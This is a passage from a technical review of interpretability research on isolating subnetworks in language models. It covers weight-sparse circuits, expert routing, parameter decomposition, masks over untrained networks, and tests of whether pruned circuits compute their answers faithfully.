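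They preferred averages to values from an altered prompt because the altered prompt's values can hide whatever the two prompts have in common. In the set-or-string task, for example, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so a search using those values could drop the nodes that copy the name.

At any given task loss, circuits in the sparse model were roughly 16 times smaller than circuits in a dense model with the same pretraining loss. Removing a circuit from the sparse model badly damaged its performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

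Part of the 16-fold difference arises because circuit size is measured in edges. The search removes nodes, so a circuit includes every nonzero weight between the nodes that remain. Ten dimensions feeding ten neurons have 100 edges in a dense model, but might have only 10 or 20 in a sparse one. The difference therefore reflects fewer edges per node as well as fewer nodes. Having fewer edges per node is still a gain, because it makes the circuits possible to trace by hand.

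A much smaller experiment gives more direct evidence that sparsity itself separates tasks. In *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) trained a multilayer perceptron to compute five functions of two binary numbers a and b, such as a + b and ab, and varied only the penalty on its weights. For each function, they kept the weights that affected it most, up to about a quarter of each matrix, and set the rest to zero. Without a penalty, the resulting parts only partly preserved their functions. With a fairly strong penalty on the absolute size of the weights, the parts were much smaller and worked almost as well as the full network on their own function, but less well on the others. A penalty on squared weights, which shrinks weights without making them exactly zero, produced larger and less accurate parts.

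The separation was strongest in the last hidden layer, while the first layer remained largely shared. Shi, Ouyang and Qian also reconnected some of the parts, without retraining, along a different path to compute a composite function the network had learned. They found a similar pattern in a transformer with only 32 dimensions, but neither network processed language.

### From the opening quote to the closing one

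The circuit for closing a string is small enough to follow from input to output. In one example, the prompt contains a string that opens with a double quotation mark.

1. Two neurons in the first MLP respond to the opening token. One is positive for either type of quotation mark, so it marks where the string began. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. The MLP writes both values to the residual stream at that position.
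3. A later attention head uses the first value as its key and the second as its value. Its query at the end of the string is a constant positive number, so the opening mark gets the most attention.
4. The head copies the positive value to the end of the string, which raises the score for a double closing mark. After a single opening mark, the copied value would be negative and favour a single closing mark.

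The whole circuit has 12 nodes and nine edges. Its main components have 41 edges to the rest of the network, so most of their connections serve other purposes. The dense bigram table cannot solve this task because its output depends only on the last token, which is the same for both types of string.

Gao and colleagues also traced a circuit that determines whether a Python list needs one closing bracket or two. One attention head averages a signal for open brackets over all earlier tokens, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. For a fixed number of brackets, the average falls as the text gets longer. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give 0.2, but two among 40 give 0.05, less than the 0.1 from one bracket among 10. If this account of the circuit is right, the full model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. It did, as did dense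 models of similar ability.

A correct prediction about the unpruned model is better evidence than a low task loss, because the mask search never optimised for such predictions. But Gao and colleagues chose to interpret this circuit and two others because the circuits looked simple, and their description of this one leaves out 59 attention channels and neurons. For more complex tasks, features are still spread over several nodes that also do other work. The circuits also fell short of a stricter test, which replaces the removed nodes' values with values from other random texts instead of with their averages. A later replication gives reason to doubt that the circuits reflect how the sparse models compute their answers.

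### What the zeros cost

When more of the weights in a model of a given size are zero, its circuits are smaller but it is less capable, as measured by pretraining loss. Making the model wider improves this trade-off. If the total number of weights grows while the number of nonzero weights stays fixed, the model gets better at prediction and its circuits shrink.

However, Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of comparable ability, both in training and in use. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations per second on dense blocks of numbers, but irregular zeros break up those blocks and leave the work to other circuits, which can perform only about 60 trillion. This is also why masking scattered weights doesn't speed up a model.

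Gao and colleagues think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable dense ones. They also had trouble keeping circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The November 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* still lists both the cost and this limit as open problems.

They therefore tried to connect a sparse model to an existing dense one by training the sparse model together with maps, called bridges, that translate between the two models' activations at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's value for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. This suggests that the two models represent the type of quotation mark in compatible ways, but it does not isolate a part of the dense model that works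 alone.

### Experts that work in groups

A model can also learn to divide its work between larger units, which take less compute to run than scattered weights. In a mixture-of-experts model, many small MLPs called experts replace each large MLP, and a router picks a few of them for every token. The experts in a standard model are still hard to separate, because the router tends to choose them by surface features, such as whether a token is a preposition or a proper name, so a text on any subject uses most of them.

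*EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) restricts which experts the router can choose during training. For each document, the router averages its expert scores over all the tokens and uses the averages to pick a pool of experts. Every token in the document must then use experts from that pool. Since a document usually stays on one subject, experts that are often in the same pool come to specialise in the same subjects. The pool size varies randomly between documents so that the model also learns to work with small pools.

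Researchers trained a model with 14 billion weights and 128 experts per layer on a trillion tokens, then kept only the experts that the router ranked highest for a given subject. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the models lost on exam questions, averaged over subjects such as maths and history.

| Experts kept | EMO | Standard model |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | about 1 | about 10 |
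| 12.5% | about 3 | about 15 |

Both full models score about 42% on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions on which guessing scores 25%. A loss of 15 points therefore removes most of the standard model's roughly 17-point lead over guessing. EMO's separation reduces general ability little, if at all. The full EMO model matches the standard one on MMLU but scores slightly lower on some other tests, such as 12.0% instead of 13.9% on school maths problems.

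This is the largest model here in which the kept part ran alone, and deleting whole experts saves memory. The parts are coarse, though, because every subset keeps all the attention layers and one expert that every token uses, and covers a whole subject rather than a single task. Wang, Bhagia and Min suggest, as a future use, that developers could switch off experts for unwanted subjects. Their accuracy figures are for the part they kept, so they do not show that the discarded experts lack the tested ability.

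### Rewriting the weights of an ordinary model

Retraining doesn't help someone understand a model that already exists. The alternative is to divide the model's weights differently, into rank-1 matrices. A rank-1 matrix has one input direction v and one output direction u. Given an input x, it outputs (v · x)u, which is u scaled by how much of v is in x.

The three features in two neurons show how this helps. Suppose the next weight matrix gives each feature its own output, and the layer then sets negative numbers to zero. The matrix is the sum of three rank-1 pieces, each of which reads one feature's direction and writes to one output. When B is active, the outputs for A, B and C are −0.5, 1 and −0.5, which become 0, 1 and 0. The result is the same if we remove the pieces for A and C, only one of them, or half of each, so only B's piece affects the result on this input.

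Singular value decomposition, the standard way to split a matrix, cannot find these three pieces because it produces only directions at right angles, and no more of them than the matrix has rows or columns. Here it would yield two pieces for three features. Its directions can still be useful. Ahmad and colleagues trained masks over the singular directions of GPT-2 small's matrices and kept about 9% of them on IOI. Accuracy fell from 79% to 70%, and the KL divergence from the full model was 0.21. On choosing "he" or "she", keeping about 3% of the directions gave 75% accuracy, compared with 77% for the full model. But most of the removed directions carried values from altered prompts, so the kept part did not run alone.

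In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead approximate each matrix as a product of two sparse ones. Each resulting unit reads from and writes to only a few dimensions. The method needs little or no data. On Qwen3.5-27B, a model with 27 billion weights, it needed fewer connections than competing methods to reach the same task performance. In that experiment they rewrote a single MLP matrix and left the rest of the model running. In GPT-2 small they rewrote all 48 attention and MLP matrices, but had to retrain the nonzero values afterwards.

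### What parameter decomposition requires

Parameter decomposition is a more ambitious way to find rank-1 pieces. It trains them to meet four requirements:

- The pieces add up to the original weights.
- On any given input, the model needs as few of them as possible.
- Removing the pieces it doesn't need, in any combination and to any degree, leaves the output unchanged.
- Each piece is as simple as possible.

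Braun and colleagues split each weight matrix into rank-1 pieces and a remainder Δ that add up to the original matrix. A second network uses the model's activations to predict the importance g of each piece for each token, from 0 (not needed) to 1 (needed). Each piece is then multiplied by m, which can be any value between g and 1. A piece with importance 1 therefore always stays on, while one with importance 0 may be on, off or anywhere in between. Training lowers the importance values as far as possible while keeping the KL divergence from the original model small.

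The result depends on how the multipliers are chosen. Ordinary mask training turns off everything outside the mask at once. Suppose two pieces add 5 and −5 to the same output. Removing both changes nothing, so the mask could leave both out even though the model needs each to cancel the other. Braun and colleagues therefore use adversarial ablation, which uses gradient ascent to search for the permitted multipliers that do the most damage. In this example, it would leave one piece on and turn the other off, changing the output by 5. Training can prevent this only by marking both pieces as important.

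Adversarial ablation also rules out one kind of decomposition that would pass the ordinary test but contain nothing about how the model works. This kind has a separate made-up piece for every training text, each designed to produce the right output when all the others are off. Adversarial ablation can leave the other pieces partly on, and they then interfere and make the output wrong.

A rank-1 piece is already simple, but it can still combine two unrelated functions. An extra penalty on pieces that many inputs need makes training more likely to split them. Braun and colleagues say that they have no principled measure of simplicity and that other choices might work better.

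Given the prompt "The princess lost", the model that Braun and colleagues studied predicts "her" with a probability of 0.59. An ordinary search found six pieces that raise this to 0.90 when all the others are off. Some of the six encode that a princess is female, and the rest detect a verb that often comes before a pronoun. But when an adversary could turn the other pieces on or off, the probability fell below 0.0005. A search that used adversarial ablation kept 150 pieces, and with those, "her" had a probability of 0.44 in the worst case the adversary found.

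The six pieces can produce the answer by themselves. According to Braun and colleagues, they don't suppress other continuations, which is unnecessary when the components that favour those continuations are off. This may help explain why the DiscoGP subnetwork that Haider and colleagues tested on IOI was so much more confident than the full model. Braun and colleagues expect the problem wherever researchers train masks without an adversary, which would include DiscoGP and Edge Pruning.

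### From toy networks to a language model

Earlier versions of parameter decomposition worked mainly on toy networks. Braun and colleagues applied their version to a complete but small language model with four layers and 67 million weights. They decomposed all 24 attention and MLP matrices, which hold about 28 million of those weights, but not the embeddings. This produced 9,972 active pieces, of which the model needs an average of 205 per token.

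Using only the pieces with nonzero importance raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. The pieces are only partly robust to the adversary. The KL divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful multipliers and 40 after 320 steps. Braun and colleagues argue that complete robustness may not be desirable, because an adversary can combine many individually harmless bits of interference to change the output. They do not know how much robustness is enough.

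These 205 pieces are not a self-contained subnetwork either, because a part that works alone needs a fixed set of pieces for a whole task, and these change from token to token. The network that selects them also takes the original model's activations as input, so the full model has to run first.

### A model that only handles CSS

Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) produced such a list in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*. Their method decomposes only the part of a model that processes a chosen kind of text and leaves everything else in the remainder Δ.

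The method trains on two streams of text, one chosen and one ordinary. The adversary can switch Δ off only on the chosen text, so the rank-1 pieces have to reproduce the output there by themselves. The penalty for using pieces applies to both streams, which pushes any mechanism that the chosen text never uses into Δ. The ordinary text is necessary because a narrow set of prompts exercises only some directions in the model. Without it, the pieces could have any effect along the other directions, and removing a piece could damage unrelated abilities.

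Vigouroux and Sharkey first tested whether the method gives consistent results, using the prompts "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which programmers nearly always complete with "np" and "pd". A search on both prompts together found 77 pieces, 69 of which closely matched pieces found by searching on one prompt alone. In a larger model with 12 layers, they then swapped the output directions of two pairs of pieces. The model then completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", while its predictions on most other text hardly changed. The search had not been trained to make such swaps work, so the result is good evidence that the pieces hold these associations.

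For CSS, they used the same four-layer model as Braun and colleagues and trained on CSS files without comments, since comments contain ordinary English. The search returned 1,638 pieces and took about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition. They then built a model from these pieces alone. The KL divergence between its predictions and the original model's was about 0.6 on CSS and at least 2 on every other language they tried. At 0.6, tokens that were likely under the original model keep a little over half their probability on a geometric average, and at 2 they keep about a seventh. On English, the CSS-only model mostly predicted "the", and on Python it predicted "count".

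The CSS-only model comes close to being a self-contained subnetwork for a whole language rather than for a choice between two words. It runs without averages or altered prompts standing in for the missing parts. However, its pieces are not a subset of the original weights. Each piece consists of two vectors with 1,536 or 3,840 numbers in total, depending on the matrix. Together, the pieces hold between 2.5 and 6.3 million numbers, which is 9–22% as many as the matrices they come from, compared with densities of about 2% for DiscoGP on IOI. The model also matches the original only fairly well, even on CSS.

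Many of the 1,638 pieces are also active on text other than CSS, so Vigouroux and Sharkey could not delete them all without harming the model in general. They looked instead for pieces that are often active on CSS and rarely elsewhere. One responds to indentation in CSS but not in Python. Removing such pieces one at a time made the model worse at CSS and did not change its performance on other languages.

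Vigouroux and Sharkey caution that the pieces depend on the choice of text. The numpy and pandas prompts activate 1,708 pieces of the full decomposition, whereas the targeted search describes the same computation with 77, partly by merging pieces that are always active together on those prompts. They also caution that deleting a short memorised phrase is much easier than deleting general knowledge. Their largest model is only about the size of GPT-2 small, and larger ones may bring new problems.

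They also checked for redundancy, because if the model has two mechanisms for the same function, the search can keep one and leave the other in Δ. They compared the effect of removing a piece from the extracted part with the effect of removing it from the full model. If the removal hurts the extracted part but barely affects the full model, something in the rest of the model is probably compensating. The test detected the duplicates in a toy network that they had trained to do the same job twice. It found none for the numpy and pandas prompts but found signs of them for CSS, so the 1,638 pieces probably do not include everything in the model that can process CSS.

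## Does an isolated subnetwork compute its answer as the full model does?

An isolated subnetwork does not always compute its answer as the full model does. A mask search can find a working subnetwork in untrained weights, so a subnetwork's high score does not by itself show that the full model uses the same computation. In small weight-sparse language models, a replication found circuits that were compact and easy to read but worked differently from the models they came from.

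The tests of fidelity, completeness and density measure only outputs and size, so a subnetwork can pass them without computing its answers as the full model does. Mechanistic faithfulness is the further requirement that the two computations be the same. For example, a subnetwork that does IOI by always copying the second name is not mechanistically faithful to a model that identifies the name that appears only once, even if the subnetwork scores 100%.

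A search for a subnetwork can create a solution that the full model doesn't use. Suppose two nodes affect the logit for the word "when" at the end of a sentence about a named person. The first adds 4 after a woman's name and subtracts 4 after a man's, and the second does the reverse. In the full model they cancel, so the name has no effect on "when". A mask that keeps the first node and drops the second gives a subnetwork that favours "when" after women's names, which the full model never does, even though all the subnetwork's weights come from it.

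### Masks over untrained networks

Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019), in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, studied a procedure that trains a network, removes its smallest weights, resets the others to their initial values and trains again. The network usually did better if the removed weights were held at zero than if they were held at their initial values. They argue that the removed weights had mostly been moving towards zero during training, so masking them, which sets them to zero, moves them further in the same direction and is therefore a form of training.

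They then froze a network's random weights and trained only the mask. On MNIST's handwritten digits, the masked network reached 95.3% accuracy, compared with 97.7% for a network with trained weights. On CIFAR-10's small photographs, the masked network reached 65.4%, compared with 75.4% for the trained one. Random guessing would score 10% on both datasets.

Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues got a similar result on ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs, in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019). They kept about 21 million weights, 30% of those in a large untrained network, and the resulting subnetwork was 73.3% accurate. A trained network with about 22 million weights had the same accuracy.

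Ramanujan and colleagues explain their result with a counting argument. Let q be the probability that a given subnetwork works well enough, and let S be the number of subnetworks. If the subnetworks were independent, the probability that none of them works would be (1 − q)^S. A layer with 1,000 weights has more than 10^260 subnetworks that keep 300 of them, so even if only one in 10^100 worked, we would expect at least 10^160 working subnetworks. Real subnetworks share weights, so they are not independent, and the paper offers the argument only as intuition for very wide networks. The argument fits their finding that subnetworks worked best when they kept 30–70% of the weights, since the number of possible subnetworks is largest at 50%.

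A search over masks has a lot of room to learn a task, even when each mask keeps few weights and the search never changes their values. The number of masks that keep 2% of GPT-2 small's 85 million maskable weights has about 3.6 million digits, so the choice of one mask can store up to 12 million bits of information.

The result also extends to language. In *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021) trained masks over a single random layer to translate text. With trained, unmasked embeddings, the subnetworks reached 98% of a small trained transformer's score on one translation test and 92% of a larger one's on another. Trained embeddings also helped Chang and Bergen find a good bigram predictor by masking random weights.

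None of this proves that a mask over a trained model has created its solution. One commenter on the weight-sparse replication argued that someone who searches enough random scraps of metal will eventually find a usable screw, but the shape of a screw can still tell us something about its purpose. It is more useful to measure how much better the search does on a trained model than on an untrained one.

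In *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021) searched for subnetworks of BERT, an older language model, by training masks together with a new classifier on top. They did this for three tasks: labelling parts of speech, identifying which words depend on which, and finding names of people and places. For comparison, they repeated the search with random weights in BERT's layers, and then with random embeddings as well.

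| Task | Trained BERT | Random layers | Random layers and embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 93.4 | 87.5 | 71.5 |
| Word dependencies | 86.9 | 54.3 | 39.8 |
| Names | 87.9 | 68.1 | 30.8 |

The 93.4 for parts of speech is the weakest evidence about BERT's layers, even though it looks like the best result, because random layers do almost as well. Many words are nearly always nouns or nearly always verbs, so the embeddings already contain most of the answer. The 33-point gap between trained and random layers on word dependencies is much better evidence that the layers learned something in training that a mask can isolate. In trained BERT, the kept weights were also concentrated in particular layers, which differed by task, while in the random version they were spread evenly.

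Cao and colleagues' masks removed whole neurons, so they had only about 55,000 entries. A mask over the individual weights of GPT-2 small has about 1,500 times as many and might do much better on random weights. When they instead used a mask with only 72 entries, each of which kept or removed a whole matrix, it still did well on parts of speech and word dependencies. A mask that small can store very little about a task, although the trained classifier on top can store more.

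*Break It Down* (2023) also includes a random-weight control. It explains that if the same search gave the same results on an untrained network, the subnetworks' behaviour would not be evidence of what the trained model had learned.

### A replication of the weight-sparse circuits

In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, posted on the forum LessWrong, a member of the Anthropic Fellows Program repeated the main experiments of Gao and colleagues, who had trained models with most weights at zero and pruned them to small circuits. The fellow used simple stories instead of Python code to train two-layer models with 0.5 to 1.3 million nonzero weights.

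The first of the three tasks was to choose "he" or "she" to match a name, as in "when leo ran to the beach, he". The second was a simplified version of IOI, with prompts such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". The third was to end a sentence with a question mark or a full stop.

The finding that sparse models have smaller circuits than a dense model at the same task loss mostly replicated. It held for all three sparse models on the two pronoun tasks, but for only two of them on the punctuation task, where the difference was also smaller. The circuits also looked interpretable. The fellow then checked whether they matched what the full models were doing, and found four kinds of problem.

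The search also found a circuit for a task that makes no sense. The fellow changed the "he" or "she" task so that the right continuation was "when" after a woman's name and "is" after a man's, as in "when rita went to the woods, when". A circuit of about 30 nodes picked the right word from the whole vocabulary over 95% of the time. The real task needed only about 10 nodes for a similar loss, which is somewhat reassuring, but 30 is still very few for something the model was never trained to do. However, the nonsense task still requires telling men's names from women's, which the trained model can already do. The result is therefore better evidence that a search can connect an existing signal to a new output than that it can build everything from scratch.

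The circuit for the "he" or "she" task also left out a step that the full model relies on. It used a single attention head, which in the full model attends strongly from the last token to the name. The circuit contained none of the head's query or key nodes, so its attention was spread evenly over all the tokens. It still worked because the values it kept were large on names and close to zero elsewhere. For example, if the value is 7 on "leo" and 0 on the other six tokens of the prompt, even attention gives an average of 1, which has the same sign as the 6.3 the head would give with 90% of its attention on the name.

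Some nodes changed their meaning after pruning. In an IOI circuit, one node at the last token was positive if the first name was a woman's and negative if it was a man's, and it lowered the score for "him" accordingly. In the full model, its value there did not depend on the first name. A node in a punctuation circuit detected questions, but in the full model its value at the end of a sentence did not predict whether the sentence was a question. A third change is less worrying because the node may carry the same distinction with a shifted baseline. It was negative on women's names in the circuit and positive on men's names in the full model, so its value was apparently higher for men in both.

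The circuits also failed on prompts that differed slightly from those used in the search. In the simplified IOI prompts, the two names always had opposite genders. A circuit could therefore choose the right pronoun by correctly matching it to the first name, or by wrongly choosing the opposite gender to the second name. These rules give different answers when both names have the same gender. After "when leo went to the shop, alex urged", the correct rule gives "him" and the wrong one gives "her".

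In 100 runs of the search on one model, differing only in the random starting masks and the order of the data, 77 reached the target loss of 0.15. Many of the 77 resulting circuits had evidently learned the wrong rule, because they gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender prompts, while the full model chose the right pronoun on 81% of those prompts.

The full model may still have contained the wrong rule despite these failures. It did slightly better on opposite-gender prompts, at 89%, as we would expect if it used mainly the first name but also had a weaker mechanism based on the second. In that case, the search would have isolated a real mechanism that does not usually decide the answer, and the circuit would still be a poor guide to what the model does on new prompts.

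### How layer normalisation magnifies a weak signal

The fellow suspected that pruned circuits reach a low loss partly because of layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before each component reads it. Removing most of the nodes reduces the stream's magnitude, so the final normalisation scales up what is left. A circuit that contributes only a little towards the right answer can then assign that answer a very high probability.

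As a made-up example, suppose the final residual stream has four numbers, and normalisation divides each by their root mean square (the square root of the average of their squares). The logit difference ("she" minus "he") is six times the first number after normalisation. In the full model the stream is (4, 8, 8, 0). The squares average 36, so the root mean square is 6. The first number becomes 4/6, and the logit difference is 4.

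Four nodes each add 1 to the first entry of the residual stream. A circuit keeps only one of these nodes. When the circuit runs without the rest of the model, the stream is (1, 1, 1, 1), which has a root mean square of 1.

| Version | First number | Divided by | Logit difference | Probability of "she" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 4 | 6 | 4 | 98.2% |
| One node kept | 1 | 1 | 6 | 99.8% |
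| One node kept, scale frozen | 1 | 6 | 1 | 73.1% |
| Two nodes kept, scale frozen | 2 | 6 | 2 | 88.1% |

The circuit keeps a quarter of the signal, yet it gives its answer a higher probability than the full model does. In the last two rows, the circuit has to use the full model's scale of 6. With a single node, it then gives the correct answer less than the 86% probability required for a loss of 0.15, so it needs a second node.

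Measurements in the replication fit this account. The residual stream before the final normalisation was smaller in the pruned model than in the full one. When the fellow saved the normalisation scales from the full model and used them in the pruned one, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss.

Zhou and colleagues had seen a related effect in untrained image networks when they multiplied the surviving weights in each layer by the ratio of total weights to weights kept. In their deepest network, this raised the best mask's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 65.3% to 76.3%, close to the 78.3% the network reached with trained weights.

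The final normalisation multiplies all the logits by roughly the same factor, so it hardly affects which of two answers has the higher logit. It therefore distorts loss and KL divergence more than accuracy. This may be another reason why the DiscoGP subnetwork that Haider and colleagues tested was so overconfident.

Freezing the scales did not reliably make the circuits more faithful. In the larger of two sparse models, circuits found with frozen scales did better on same-gender prompts than ordinary circuits did, but in the smaller model they did worse. The fellow had no explanation, but noted that all 100 runs for each model and task shared one set of tuned search settings, so a lucky or unlucky choice of settings could have affected all of them.

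Frozen scales also come from running the full model on the same prompt, so a subnetwork that uses them is not self-contained. Using one average scale for all prompts would avoid this.

### How far the criticism reaches

The fellow limits the criticism to the pruning method. The results are only weak evidence about whether training with sparse weights is a good idea, and a better search might still find smaller circuits in sparse models than in dense ones. The fellow recommends finding a good measure of faithfulness, changing the search to satisfy it, and repeating the comparison. Until then, making circuits smaller at a given loss is a poor goal, because it can favor misleading circuits.

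Gao and colleagues replaced removed nodes with their averages, whereas the fellow's replication used zeros because they gave smaller circuits. In hindsight, the fellow thinks averages might have given more faithful circuits, though with about 100 nodes for the "he" or "she" task instead of about 10. This surprised a commenter, who had generally found that averages gave smaller circuits than zeros. Because the fellow used zeros, the four problems are direct evidence against circuits found that way, but only a reason for suspicion about the original ones. They also bear on DiscoGP, which uses zeros too, although on dense models.

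Gao and colleagues considered whether averages could make a circuit look better than it is. They argued that pushing a model into an unnatural state should hurt its performance much more often than help it. This is probably true of a mask chosen at random. But a search tries many masks and keeps the ones that help, so a good search may well find one that improves the score by accident, even if such masks are very rare.

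A researcher who helped develop parameter decomposition argued similarly in the comments that, in a large model, a search that removes everything outside the circuit at once can get almost any result with very few nodes. They recommended removing random subsets of the other nodes instead, or using adversarial ablation.

This would expose the circuit in the example about "when". If the adversary leaves the second node on, that node cancels the first again, and the circuit no longer favours "when". It would also expose the circuit that benefited from normalisation. The adversary can remove the three other nodes that favour "she" and leave everything else running. The stream is then (1, 8, 8, 0), with a root mean square of 5.7, and the probability of "she" falls from 99.8% to about 74%. The commenter therefore sees no need to freeze the scales.

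The adversary also needs limits, because it could otherwise break even a faithful circuit by exploiting random noise on individual prompts. The commenter's group makes it choose the same removals for every prompt in a batch.

### What a claim of faithfulness should survive

Before claiming that a subnetwork works as the full model does, a researcher should run the same search on a model with random weights and on a nonsense task, where there is nothing to find. A search that succeeds on random weights can build the computation itself, while one that succeeds on a nonsense task can redirect signals that the trained model already has. The researcher should also compare the size of each control circuit with that of the real one at the same loss, as the fellow did with 10 and 30 nodes. There is no agreed standard for how many times smaller the real circuit must be to be convincing.

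The subnetwork should also behave like the full model on new inputs, especially those on which plausible rules give different answers. Testing more prompts from the original templates is not enough, since a shortcut that works on the first thousand will usually work on the next thousand. Prompts with same-gender names or a mixed order of names are good choices. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines the inputs on which a circuit's output differs most from the full model's. It tests known circuits for IOI, greater-than and docstring completion, where an average over prompts could hide the worst cases.

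Some circuits can be used to correctly predict how the model handles new inputs. Gao and colleagues' account of the bracket-counting circuit implies that an unmatched open bracket earlier in the text should make the model treat a flat list as nested. When they put one in a code comment before a flat list, the model closed the list with two brackets instead of one.

Even if a subnetwork and the full model agree on new inputs, they may compute their answers differently, as the researcher Georg Lange points out. Two models can both multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school, so comparing their answers cannot show that their methods differ. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a similar problem with cross-layer transcoders, which are trained replacements for a model's MLPs that researchers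 use to trace computations. In a toy model whose workings were known, transcoders could replace a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps. The resulting explanation matched the model's behaviour but left out the intermediate stages.

Researchers therefore also need to compare activations inside the subnetwork with those in the full model. The exact values will often differ because the subnetwork's components receive less input, so it is more informative to check whether a node distinguishes the same prompts in both. In the replication, the IOI and punctuation nodes did not. Researchers can compare attention patterns in the same way.

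A stronger version of this check changes the full model to fit the explanation. In the circuit for closing quotation marks, Gao and colleagues described one query in an attention head as constant. When they fixed it at a constant value in the full model, the loss on ordinary code rose by only 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 when they removed the head's output. The simplification is therefore fairly accurate outside the task too. They also accept a stricter standard from causal scrubbing, which is that swapping two values of a node should not affect performance if the explanation treats them as having the same meaning. Their circuits met this standard on some tasks but not all.

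Checking whether a circuit contains the model's most important nodes is a less reliable test. The fellow ranked nodes by how much removing each one raised the loss, and every circuit examined contained few of the top 20. But many of the missing nodes were active on almost all text, and the fellow suspects they mainly keep activations in their normal range.

Partial ablations, such as those Braun and colleagues let an adversary choose, are the most demanding test. These include turning off everything else, so a set of components that passes on a given input can also do that computation alone. But a set that works alone can fail when some of the rest of the model is restored. Passing probably requires a larger set, as it did for "The princess lost", where the search with an adversary kept 150 pieces instead of six.

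## Does each task have only one such subnetwork?

A task can have many such subnetworks. In GPT-2 small, researchers have found two that each do IOI perfectly when run alone and share only 4% of their edges. It is less clear whether such subnetworks work in different ways. Chen and colleagues think a model contains several competing mechanisms for one task. Makou, Niu and colleagues, in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, think searches return different descriptions of the same mechanism.

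### A second subnetwork for every task

Chen and colleagues trained edge masks with DiscoGP's objective plus a penalty for keeping edges that earlier subnetworks contain, to steer each new search away from those subnetworks. They call this method Overlap-Aware Sheaf Repulsion. The masks again cover only edges and replace the removed ones with zeros.

Overlap is the number of edges two subnetworks share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The table shows one pair for each task. The last column gives the overlap of a different pair, found from two random starting points without the penalty.

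| Task | Accuracy of first | Accuracy of second | Overlap | Overlap without penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 100% | 100% | 4.1% | 18.5% |
| Pronoun gender | 96.0% | 95.3% | 6.2% | 21.0% |
| Pronoun number | 98.0% | 91.3% | 5.3% | 21.1% |
| Determiner–noun | 100% | 96.2% | 5.8% | 22.8% |
| Same, irregular noun | 100% | 99.0% | 6.2% | 19.7% |
| Same, with adjective | 98.5% | 97.0% | 7.5% | 23.5% |
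| Same, with both | 100% | 99.0% | 6.4% | 25.9% |
| Docstring | 98.9% | 100% | 11.0% | 21.3% |

Chen and colleagues say that these overlaps are close to what chance would produce. For IOI this is slightly too strong. The two subnetworks have 1,158 and 1,289 edges, so two random sets of the same sizes would share about

1,158 × 1,289 / 32,491 ≈ 46 edges,

an overlap of 1.9%. The real pair shares 96 edges, about twice as many. Without the penalty the difference is much larger: one pair with 897 and 971 edges shared 292, where chance would give 27. Left to itself, the search keeps going back to the same edges, and the penalty removes most of that tendency.

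The 4.1% is also the lowest overlap among the IOI pairs. In a separate series of 20 penalised searches, the first two subnetworks overlapped by 12.9%.

The two IOI subnetworks share few edges, but they use many of the same heads and MLPs. They keep 68% and 73% of the model's nodes, and these nodes overlap by 64%, compared with about 54% for two random selections of the same sizes. The shared components receive different combinations of earlier outputs in each subnetwork. The few shared edges are mostly in the early layers.

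### What twenty searches have in common

Chen and colleagues conclude that repeated searches for a task's subnetwork do not converge on a common core. They ran 20 searches per task and counted the edges that appeared in every result. If a task had one true subnetwork and the searches differed only in the random edges they added, all 20 results should contain that subnetwork. On IOI in GPT-2 small, an average subnetwork had more than 900 edges, but only 20 edges were common to all the searches without the penalty, and 11 with it. For the other tasks in GPT-2 small, between 9 and 50 edges were common to all searches. Pythia-160M gave a similar result, with 39 edges common to all 20 penalised IOI searches and 11,470 that appeared in at least one.

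If 20 sets of 929 edges, the average size in the penalised IOI searches, were drawn at random, almost certainly no edge would appear in all of them (the expected number is about 10⁻²⁶). Together they would cover about 14,300 edges, while the sets the searches found covered 7,382. So the searches draw from a restricted part of the graph, and chance can't explain the handful of edges that all 20 sets share.

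Requiring an edge to appear in all 20 searches is also very strict. Suppose 100 edges each have a 90% chance of being in any given subnetwork. Each edge then has a 0.9²⁰, or 12%, chance of appearing in all 20, so about 12 of the 100 would survive. The intersection can therefore be small even when many more edges appear in almost every search.

How quickly the intersection shrinks gives a rough idea of that group's size. On IOI without the penalty, the second search cut the shared edges from 897 to 292, and the third cut them to 128. After ten searches 32 were left, and the next ten removed only 12 of those, so an edge that had survived ten searches had roughly a 95% chance of surviving each further one. This suggests that nearly every search keeps the same few dozen edges, along with several hundred that could be exchanged for others.

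### Why can the complement fail?

Complements of IOI subnetworks score about 46% on average in the completeness tests, slightly worse than guessing. This is odd, because the complement of the first IOI subnetwork contains 1,193 (93%) of the second one's 1,289 edges, and the second subnetwork scores 100% alone.

The second subnetwork may need some of the 96 missing edges, or the roughly 30,000 other edges in the complement may interfere with it. Running the second subnetwork alone without those 96 edges would distinguish between these explanations. A related experiment favours the first. When Chen and colleagues removed three particular edges from their penalised IOI subnetworks, average accuracy fell to 52.3%.

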